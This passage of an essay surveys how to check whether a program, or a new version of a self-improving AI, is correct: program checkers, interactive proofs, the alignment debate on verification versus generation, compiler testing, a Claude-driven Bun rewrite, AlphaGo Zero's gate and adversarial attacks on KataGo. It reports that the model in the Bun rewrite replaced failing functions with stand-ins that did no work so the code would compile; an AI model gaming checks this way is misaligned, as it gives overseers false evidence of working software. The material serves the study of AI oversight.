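Freivalds' check relies on a special property of matrices. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, gave a general definition. A program checker for a function f receives a program P and an input x, and it may run P on other inputs as well. It has to meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
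- If P gives the wrong answer on x, the checker rejects with high probability.

If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the checker may give either verdict. The checker must also be different from any known program for f and simpler, since otherwise it could just recompute the answer and might repeat the same mistake.

A standard example is testing whether two networks of points joined by lines are the same, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a program P reports that networks G and H differ. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels, and runs P on G and the shuffled copy. If G and H really differ and P is correct, P will report "same" exactly when the copy came from G. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of G looks just like a shuffled copy of H, so P's answers are unrelated to the coin and match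 it only half the time. The chance that a wrong report passes twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

If P reports instead that G and H are the same, the checker uses P to find the relabelling, so it doesn't need its own method for comparing large networks. It marks a point in G and tries marking each point in H until P reports that the marked networks are the same. It repeats this for each point in G, then compares the two networks line by line. If it can't complete a correct relabelling, it rejects the answer.

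*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises a method by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld that also corrects wrong answers. Suppose a program P is meant to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the last two digits. For 13 it returns 90 instead of 91, and it may be wrong for a few other inputs.

If we keep only the last two digits throughout, the function satisfies f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). A tester can therefore pick x and y at random and check whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). With x = 13 and y = 20, the left side is 90 + 40 = 130, which becomes 30. P(33) is 31, so the test exposes a fault. A program that multiplied by 8 would pass this test every time, so the tester also checks at random points that P(x + 1) − P(x) = 7.

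If P passes nearly all of these tests, the user can calculate P(x + r) − P(r) for a random r instead of relying on P(x). For x = 13 and r = 40, this is P(53) − P(40) = 71 − 80 = −9, which becomes 91 when we add 100. This works because x + r and r are each equally likely to be any of the hundred inputs. If P is wrong on five of them, a single calculation gives a wrong answer at most 10 per cent of the time, and the most common result over many values of r is almost certainly right.

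A program that passes the test also gives consistent corrections. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves this for functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit. If at most 1 per cent of random pairs fail the test, then for every x at least about 96 per cent of the choices of r give the same answer, minus a small allowance for estimating the probabilities.

*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* compares the method with error-correcting codes, which let a receiver restore a damaged message. It also reports that Richard Lipton found a corrector for any low-degree polynomial. Known equations connect the right answers of such a function. Nobody has an equation that connects the right answers to two legal questions with the right answer to a third, so the method does not apply to most of what people want from an intelligent machine.

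### Certificates from ordinary software

Software engineers can also design programs to produce certificates for their users. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Kurt Mehlhorn, shows why this might be useful. A user asked Mathematica 4.2, a commercial mathematics program, for the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2. No such number exists, but the program returned 2. When the user asked for the largest such x, it returned infinity.

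Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* describes programs that return a certificate along with each answer. A separate checker looks at the input, the answer and the certificate. If the answer is wrong, no certificate should pass. A certifying version of Mathematica could have reported that the two equations have no solution and supplied the certificate "subtract the first equation from the second". Doing so gives 0 = 1, so the equations cannot both be true.

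Some problems have certificates for "no" as well as "yes". Suppose a program has to decide whether a manager can divide her staff into two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they dislike. She can check either answer herself. If the division is possible, the program returns the teams. If it isn't, the program returns a ring of an odd number of people, each of whom dislikes the next. When three people all dislike one another, for example, two must end up on the same team.

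Certificates also weaken Bach's regress of debuggers, because a checker for certificates can be much simpler than the program that produces them. Yampolskiy cites estimates of between 2.3 and 50 faults per thousand lines of code. At those rates, a solver of 100,000 lines would contain between 230 and 5,000 faults, and a checker of 100 lines at most five and quite possibly none. Somebody still has to examine the checker, but the task becomes smaller at each step.

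### Weak verifiers and the Library of Babel

In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with little computing power that a claim is true, and the verifier can ask questions. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and a prover must almost never be able to convince the verifier of a false one, whatever its strategy.

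Suppose a lamp lights when at least one of two switches is on, and the prover claims to know how many settings of the switches light it. Write 1 for on and 0 for off. The formula g(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the lamp lights and 0 when it doesn't, so the right number is the sum of g over all four settings, which is 3. A dishonest prover claims that it is 4. The verifier can catch him without adding up all the settings:

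1. She asks for a formula in x alone that gives the total over both values of y. The true formula is x + 1, with values at 0 and 1 that add up to 3. To support his claim, the prover has to send a different one, such as 2x + 1, with values that add up to 4.
2. She picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and puts it in place of x. The prover's formula gives 11, so he must now defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 11. The true total is 6.
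3. She asks for a formula for g(5, y). The true one is 5 − 4y. The prover sends 5 + y, with values at 0 and 1 that add up to 11.
4. She picks another random number, say 9, and calculates g(5, 9) herself. It is −31, but the prover's formula gives 14, so she rejects his claim.

Two different straight lines cross at no more than one point, so in each round the false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the verifier's 101 possible choices. The prover therefore has a less than 2 per cent chance of avoiding detection over the two rounds. The verifier can lower this probability by choosing from a larger range. Two switches don't need this method, but a hundred switches have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and the verifier would need only a hundred rounds. The formulas may then be curves, which can cross at more than one point but still only at a few.

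Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method around 1990. Adi Shamir soon used it to prove that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. These problems include deciding whether the first player can force a win in many board games of limited length. A weak player could become convinced that a winning strategy exists without being able to find a good move herself.

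For problems like these, a reader in the Library of Babel does not need to be as intelligent as the author of the book she is looking for. If she wants the factors of a large number, she can open each book, multiply the two numbers on the first page, and throw the book away if the product is wrong. She can do this without knowing anything about how to find factors. If she wants a mathematical theorem, she can keep only the books that include a proof simple enough to check line by line. Arbon grants the machine nearly unlimited computing power, so it can look at all the books. And since the machine is searching through programs rather than books, it can also query them, as the verifier queries the prover.

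An interactive proof does not make the honest prover's work easier, though. For the hardest problems that Shamir's theorem covers, the prover may need an enormous amount of computation. The theorem guarantees that a weak verifier can recognise the right answer, but the machine still needs a program that can produce that answer.

### What a checked answer leaves open

All of these methods check individual answers. Freivalds' check can show that one product is almost certainly right, but the program that produced it may still multiply the next pair of matrices incorrectly. A user can guard against this by checking every answer before using it. A gate has to decide in advance whether to replace the old version, so it needs evidence of how the new one will do on future questions. That evidence could be the number of correct answers on a sample of questions, which leaves some uncertainty, or a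 proof about the whole program.

One of Wei's examples shows how easily people confuse checking a single case with checking a claim about all inputs. He writes that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. She can see that a photograph appears after she uploads it, but she can't see whether the site would keep it private from every possible attacker.

The methods also need a precisely defined problem. The verifier in an interactive proof has the exact formula g, and a sudoku checker has the rules. Nobody has written such rules for most of what people want from a more intelligent machine, such as good advice or a useful scientific idea.

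There is no known short certificate for the claim that one program is more intelligent than another. A new version can certify particular abilities. If it factors a number that the old version could not, anyone can confirm the result without being as intelligent as the program. But one success doesn't show whether the new version has lost other abilities. To rule out regressions, the gate would need evidence about every task the old version could do, and many of those tasks have no checkable answers.

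A self-improving machine could still make rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", under which AI will solve all tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify. He argues that training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, and when a computer can check many solutions quickly and reliably and rank them by quality. He points to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and keeps improving those that score well. One suitable problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size.

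The law depends heavily on the words "possible to solve". Factoring meets most of Wei's conditions, since a computer can check millions of proposed factors quickly and without error. But a wrong guess usually gives no hint of how close it came, so a program can't improve it bit by bit. If AI never learns to factor 2,000-digit numbers, Wei could reply that the task was impossible in practice, which makes the law hard to refute. It seems safer to claim only that machines will improve fastest where checks are easy to run and give credit for partial progress. Wei himself expects uneven results, with AI much stronger at tasks it can check.

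### The dispute over checking and producing

Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, disagree about how far examples like factoring generalise. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) says Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably wrong in his apparent view that people could not check important research done by a more capable machine. Christiano writes that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He bases this on experience in research and development and, as with most points in his list, does not argue for it in detail.

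John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues against the general claim that verification is easier than generation in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He says people who believe it tend to think of problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem, since anybody can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary program does.

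Several replies to his post point out that the example compares two different tasks. The person who writes a halting program can choose an easy one, while the checker has to deal with any program at all. One reply compares this to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is easy to make a 12-inch pile and hard to judge one of 6.0000001 inches, but the judge can ask for a taller pile. A checker can likewise send back any program that does not obviously halt, and so can a sound gate.

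Sending back unclear work helps less when someone is trying to deceive the checker. A program might look certain to halt but contain a subtle trick that keeps it running. Another reply was that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one were punishable by death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The response was that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either.

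Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, suggests using a second AI system to look for faults. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says that people will struggle to evaluate an entire code base written by a language model. But if another model points out a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real much more easily than find it herself. This again uses the one-sidedness of NP, since an input that makes the code fail is a certificate that the bug exists. As someone pointed out in reply to Wentworth, it doesn't certify that no bugs remain, so the developers can fix each fault the second system finds and still not know when they have finished. Neither side's examples settle whether language models judge answers better than they produce them, so this has to be measured.

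Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), makes a stronger case. He expects that if he researched his keyboard, water bottle, carpet or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. He didn't notice these flaws when he bought the products, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He expects research that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way, because people don't know what to pay attention to.

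In the comments below the post, Wentworth adds that choosing the best refrigerator for his own long-term values is not even in NP, because he can't write down a test that a refrigerator passes exactly when it is the best one for him. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that it had found the right one, he couldn't tell whether the proof made correct assumptions about what he values. Another participant objects that the task falls outside NP because nobody has turned it into a mathematical problem, not because it requires too much computation. This is a fair correction, but Wentworth's difficulty remains, because a certificate can confirm that an answer meets a specification and he has no specification.

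The replies also defend the ordinary buyer, arguing that someone with an hour to choose a refrigerator wants one that makes life better, and that it doesn't matter much if a month of research would have turned up a better model. One participant says that when he looks into popular products, he mostly finds good features he hadn't known about. The same standard is reasonable for a gate if an unnoticed flaw does little harm and later versions can correct it, but not if the flaw does serious damage or makes the next flaw harder to notice.

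The refrigerator example also gives little support to Arbon's claim that machines will stall near the human level. Refrigerator designers aren't more intelligent than all their customers. Buyers miss flaws because they don't know where to look, and they would still miss them if the designers were less intelligent. Manufacturers have nevertheless made better refrigerators over the years, partly because buyers do notice when their food spoils.

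## Comparing programs with each other when the right answer is unknown

A tester who has neither the right answer nor a certificate can still compare answers with each other. If two answers cannot both be right, the tester has found a fault, even without being able to work out either answer.

### Relations between a program's own answers

*Metamorphic testing*, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, checks whether a program's answers to related inputs are related as they should be. For example, sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. Suppose a programmer calculates sines with the formula x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which is accurate only when x is small. The program prints 0.4794 for x = 0.5 and 0.6413 for x = π − 0.5 (about 2.6416). These should be equal, so the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the sine of 0.5.

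The method misses any fault that affects both answers in the same way. For example, a program that prints 0 for every input satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. A tester could catch it with another relation, sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. The earlier self-test of the multiply-by-7 program was also metamorphic. Mathematicians have proved what passing means in that case, but for most software a pass shows only that the tester found no contradiction.

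The delivery firm could test its route planner in the same way. Suppose the planner returns an 84-kilometre trip for 30 addresses, then an 81-kilometre trip when the tester adds one more address. A driver who follows the second route but skips the extra stop travels at most 81 kilometres, so the first route was not the shortest. The tester finds both the mistake and a better route by running the planner twice.

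Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su tested compilers this way in "Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs" (2014). A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. The researchers ran a program on one input, noted which lines the computer never ran, and deleted some of them. The shortened program should print the same result for that input, so a different result meant that the compiler had a bug. In eleven months they reported 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

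### Several compilers, one program

*Differential testing* runs several programs that should behave alike on the same input, and testers then investigate any disagreement. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared the numbers printed at the end, each of which summarised the final values of the program's variables. When they compared three or more compilers, they suspected whichever was in the minority. This let them look for bugs even though they could not predict what number a program should print.

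The difficult part was writing programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of behaviour that it leaves undefined, such as letting some whole numbers grow too large, and 52 more for which a compiler may choose among several options. If a test program relied on any of these, two compilers could give different results and both be correct. Csmith therefore analyses each piece of code as it generates it and discards any that is unsafe. About 10 per cent of its programs apparently never finish, so a time limit stops them.

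Over three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of them the highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes the bug. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of GCC distributed with Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. GCC and LLVM already had large test suites. Adding Csmith's programs to them hardly increased the share of the compilers' code that the tests ran, but Csmith still found bugs that the suites had missed.

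Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most of the bugs were in stages that rework a compiler's internal representation of a program, and different teams had designed these representations differently. They acknowledge that their method could not detect a mistake that every compiler made.

### Voting among independently written programs

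*N-version programming* uses the same idea while the software is in use. Several teams write programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed it as a cheap way to test software, in which the tester treats an output as correct whenever two versions agree.

Both uses depend on the versions failing independently. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one input in a million. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, and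 had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right results on 99 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed just as often but independently of each other, only about 126 shared failures would be expected.

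The counts can also be used to estimate how well voting would have worked. An average program failed on about 702 of the million inputs. In a group of three picked at random from the 27, at least two would fail together on about 37 inputs, more than thirty times as many as if their failures were independent. Voting among three programs would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of about 19. A vote among all 27 would have been right every time, since no more than eight ever failed on the same input.

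Some of the shared faults came from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is mathematically valid, but rounding can make the result wrong when the angles are nearly equal. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, and so did the one by the most experienced real-time programmer. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

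Knight and Leveson had studied one problem and fairly small programs, the longest with 1,004 lines. They recommended more experiments and did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

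The compilers and the student programs show that agreement is better evidence when the people who wrote the programs are unlikely to make the same mistakes. This is a problem for a program that compares itself with its successor, because the successor will probably have many of the same faults. Cost used to be another obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. If a single model writes them all, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

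### The old version as the oracle

Regression tests already use a program's old version as the oracle. This works for any change that is meant to keep the program's behaviour the same, such as making it faster or translating it into another language. If the delivery firm rewrites its planner to use half the memory, it can run both versions on last year's addresses and treat any difference in the routes as a fault.

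When a change is meant to correct the old answers, comparing the two versions can only show a tester where they differ. The tester needs other evidence, such as the lengths of the two routes, to decide which answer is right.

### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

Both kinds of change occurred in a recent rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig, and it had memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Rust, another language, prevents many of these errors because its compiler rejects code that could cause them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had a language model translate the whole program in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the model was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. About 64 copies of the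 model worked at a time. Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that changed as little behaviour as possible, so that he could check it with Bun's existing tests. Those tests are written in TypeScript and work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. On one version of Linux, they made almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the translation only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

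The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the model had to fix before the tests could run. Sumner also had at least two other copies of the model review each change. He showed them the new code without the reasoning behind it and told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case the code compiled without errors, but a reviewer noticed that it would release memory that another part of the system was still using.

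When Sumner told the model to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced the functions that caused errors with stand-ins that did none of the work. The stand-ins compiled, but successful compilation was only a proxy for a working translation. Sumner noticed and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The stand-ins stopped appearing within a few hours.

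Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, code inside one kind of internal check always runs in Zig. In Rust's closest equivalent, the code runs during testing, but the compiler removes it from the released version. The translation had put a necessary step inside such a check, so the released program skipped it. In another case, the model left in a placeholder number, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. The tests had passed because none of them exposed these faults.

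Comparison with the old version also made an improvement look like a failure. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected it to report an error, as the Zig version did, instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so the test failed. A person who knows the test's purpose can see that this is an improvement, but a gate that only checks for the expected error would reject it.

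Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes. The old version could not have been the oracle for any of these. One bug leaked about 3 megabytes of memory every time Bun assembled a project. After 2,000 repetitions, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes and the new one 609. A tester can recognise this as a repair just by knowing that almost no program should keep using more memory for the same work. Most faults in judgement or reasoning have no such obvious symptom.

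These figures come from someone who works for the model's developer, and the 19 regressions are only those found so far. Some outside evidence suggests that the result works well enough for everyday use. Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of the tool. So a Claude model has already rewritten software that Anthropic's own coding tool runs on. But the goal was a more stable Bun that did the same things, and a machine trying to become more intelligent can't rely on its old answers in this way.

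### Choosing the better Go player by a contest

A contest can show which of two programs is better even when nobody knows the right answers. The board game Go is an example. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. People have studied the game for thousands of years without working out the best move in most positions.

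*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The network started out random, and nobody gave the program any examples of good moves. A search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games, which makes the next search stronger.

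AlphaGo Zero also had a gate. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50 per cent so that a network would not be promoted on luck alone. In each round, whichever network was kept then played 25,000 games, which were used to train later networks.

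After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to none. A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human players. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

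AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped the separate gate. Its single network changes continually and always plays its own training games, without first having to defeat an earlier version. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The match shows that a program can improve a great deal without a formal check on each version, at least when every training game ends in a reliable result. It does not show that dropping the gate helped, because the two systems also differed in other ways.

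### The reply to the giraffe argument

These results contradict Arbon's second premise, that a test needs either answers known in advance or a judge at least as intelligent as the program. Nobody supplied correct moves, and the judge was a short procedure that could score the final board but could not play Go. Arbon expected machines that learn from human labels to remain close to the level of the people who provide them. The network trained on expert moves does suggest that imitation can limit a program, but programs can also learn without such labels.

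His third premise, that simulated evolution returns only what its environment rewards, also fails to establish a limit near the human level. The premise should apply to AlphaGo Zero, which is a population of successive players in a world where people have defined what counts as winning. Its training is not strictly evolution, because it makes directed changes to the network instead of trying random mutations. The premise is true of AlphaGo Zero, since self-play in Go produces only Go players. But the designers wanted a strong Go player, and they could reward winning without knowing how to win.

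A fixed test stops rewarding improvement once a program can pass all of it, just as trees of a fixed height would stop rewarding longer necks once giraffes could reach the top. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so a strategy that used to win may stop working, and the designers don't have to keep inventing harder tests.

Only Arbon's point about proxy scores remains, since a reward may differ from what people want. Even in Go, where the reward is winning, the programs had a surprising weakness.

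### Strategies that self-play did not find

A player that beats its predecessor may still lose to a different opponent, as in rock, paper, scissors, where every choice beats one alternative and loses to the other. In self-play, a program faces only opponents much like itself.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and it also learned by self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents a program trained only to beat it. This adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It won 97 per cent of its games against a version that examined 4,096 continuations per move, although about 64 are enough for superhuman play. The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined ten million. One of the researchers learned the strategy and defeated several superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help.

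The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best human players, but according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), amateurs easily beat the adversary. The adversary wins against KataGo mainly by letting it build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's network misevaluates how much danger such a ring is in.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developers had already tried one of them, starting a small share of the self-play games from positions that lead to the trick. Tseng and colleagues themselves tried nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. Both methods taught KataGo to defeat the adversaries it had practised against, but new adversaries still found ways to win:

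| Defended version | New adversary's strategy | Continuations KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | captures a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | captures a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | captures a ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
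| After nine rounds of training | captures a long ring | 512 | 81% |

The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Tseng and colleagues trained one to professional level, but it also lost to ring attacks. They therefore ruled out the old type of network as the cause. They now suspect self-play, because an opponent that evaluates moves exactly as KataGo does is unlikely to try a strategy that KataGo rates as bad.

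The repairs helped somewhat. The defended versions are harder to beat when they search more deeply, and attacks that once won nearly every game now often win only about half. As of 2024, though, no repair had removed the weakness, and people can quickly learn to avoid the trap. Training the last adversary in the table took less than 5 per cent of the computing power that went into the program it defeated.

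AlphaGo Zero's gate would probably not detect such a fault. If the old and new networks both misjudge rings, neither will exploit the other's mistake, so the 400 games will show only which is better at ordinary play. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs that share a fault can agree on a wrong answer.

The same finding counts against Arbon's second premise and Bach's regress of debuggers. The adversary plays Go far worse than KataGo does, yet it found faults that millions of games between strong players had not exposed. Each of its wins also proves that a fault exists, and anybody can check this by replaying the game. A self-improving machine could therefore use specialised, much weaker programs to attack each new version. As with Leike's search for bugs, though, finding faults this way would not show that none remained.

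### What the rules of a game supply

Silver and colleagues list everything that AlphaGo Zero received from its designers. It had the complete rules, including which moves were legal, so it could simulate the position after any sequence of moves. Every game had to end within 722 moves, and a scoring rule then decided the winner. Human players often stop while parts of the board are still unsettled, and the usual ways of counting do not always give a clear result then, so the researchers used a more exact scoring system for training.

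With these rules a computer could play millions of games at about 0.4 seconds per move, and each game ended in a result that nobody had reason to dispute. Some useful work can be turned into a similar contest, as in the delivery firm's comparison of total kilometres. A compiler's developers could compare the speed of the programs it produces, after checking that those programs still behave correctly.

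Most tasks people want an intelligent machine to do don't come with a simulator and a scoring rule. Two versions of a medical adviser, for example, might recommend different treatments for the same patient. The patient can usually try only one first, its effects may take years to appear, and any change in the patient's health may have another cause. The versions also can't be compared by having them play against each other, because no rules determine which advice wins. They could argue their cases before a doctor, but the result would then depend on whether the doctor could tell good advice from a persuasive argument.

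## How much testing shows that a new version is better

Testers who try a new version on a sample of tasks have to estimate how it will do on the rest. The sample size they need depends on what they want to show. Showing that a program almost never fails takes far more tests than showing that it usually does better than its predecessor.

### Showing that failures are rare

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its tasks. The probability that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This probability falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the program fails on at most about 3/n of its tasks. For example, a route planner that handles 300 randomly chosen mornings correctly may still fail on one morning in a hundred.

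A requirement often quoted for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the requirement takes about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, of testing without a failure.

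In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

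Testers normally repair faults as they find them, so they could try to extrapolate from a program's rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after one repair to less than 0.08 per cent after six. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would make the program reliable enough, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

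Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and repairing them improves reliability less. In one military-style command system, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds, less than a fourfold increase, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use.

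Testers can sometimes save time by running inputs faster than the system would receive them in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. Many AI systems can also work through tasks much faster than people would normally supply them, but testers must still find out whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

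These results support Arbon's claim about complex software much better than his anecdotes do. Littlewood and Strigini attribute the limit to a shortage of information, so a more intelligent tester who only watched for failures would face it too. But the limit applies to what testers can show before people use a system. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that some systems have proved extremely reliable in use, although nobody could have demonstrated this beforehand.

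### Every new version starts a new record

A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Littlewood therefore recommends that testers of safety-critical software treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the tests it has passed since the repair. To be 99 per cent confident that a program fails on at most one demand in 1,000, testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure, or about 46,000 if the limit is one in 10,000.

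Running the current version without failure supports only modest predictions about its future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and testers know nothing else about it, they can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t₀ hours without failing. One way to derive this is to assume at the start that all failure rates are equally plausible. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A machine that replaced itself every day would run each version for at most a day, although it could accumulate more hours of operation in that time by running many copies.

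Littlewood suggests supporting a stronger claim than testing alone allows by pairing a complex main system with a backup so simple that engineers may be able to prove it correct. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup contains any fault. Even if a faulty backup always failed when the main system did, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be one in a million. This assumes that the main system's failures are unrelated to whether the backup has a fault, which is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. A self-improving machine could use the same arrangement if a simple program could take over whenever a new version failed, but no simple program could do most of the work people want from an intelligent machine.

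### Tests that resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of the tasks the program will be given. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends heavily on where people use it, and that nobody knows how to use measurements from one setting to predict reliability in another. If the delivery firm tested its program on 10,000 July mornings, it would learn little about how well the program would work in December.

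Engineers intensively tested the software that shuts down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, but the tests did not represent the demands it would meet in use, so the results could not directly establish its reliability. Experts combined the results with other evidence and concluded that they could claim a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, but not the one in 10,000 originally required. Littlewood reports that engineers later ran a test as long as the stricter figure required.

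This problem gets worse when a machine becomes more intelligent, because people are likely to give it different and harder work. Tasks that represented how people used the old version may then no longer be representative.

### Small gains

A gate only has to show that a new version is better than the old one, not that it almost never fails. Suppose the old version solves 70 per cent of the tasks in some large class and the new one solves 72 per cent. If testers try each version on a separate random set of 500 tasks, the new version will score lower about a quarter of the time.

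To plan a more reliable test, statisticians choose two error rates. The *significance level* is how often the test reports a difference between equally good versions. The *power* is how often it detects a real difference of a given size. With a significance level of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent, the number of tasks needed for each version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.02² ≈ 8,000.

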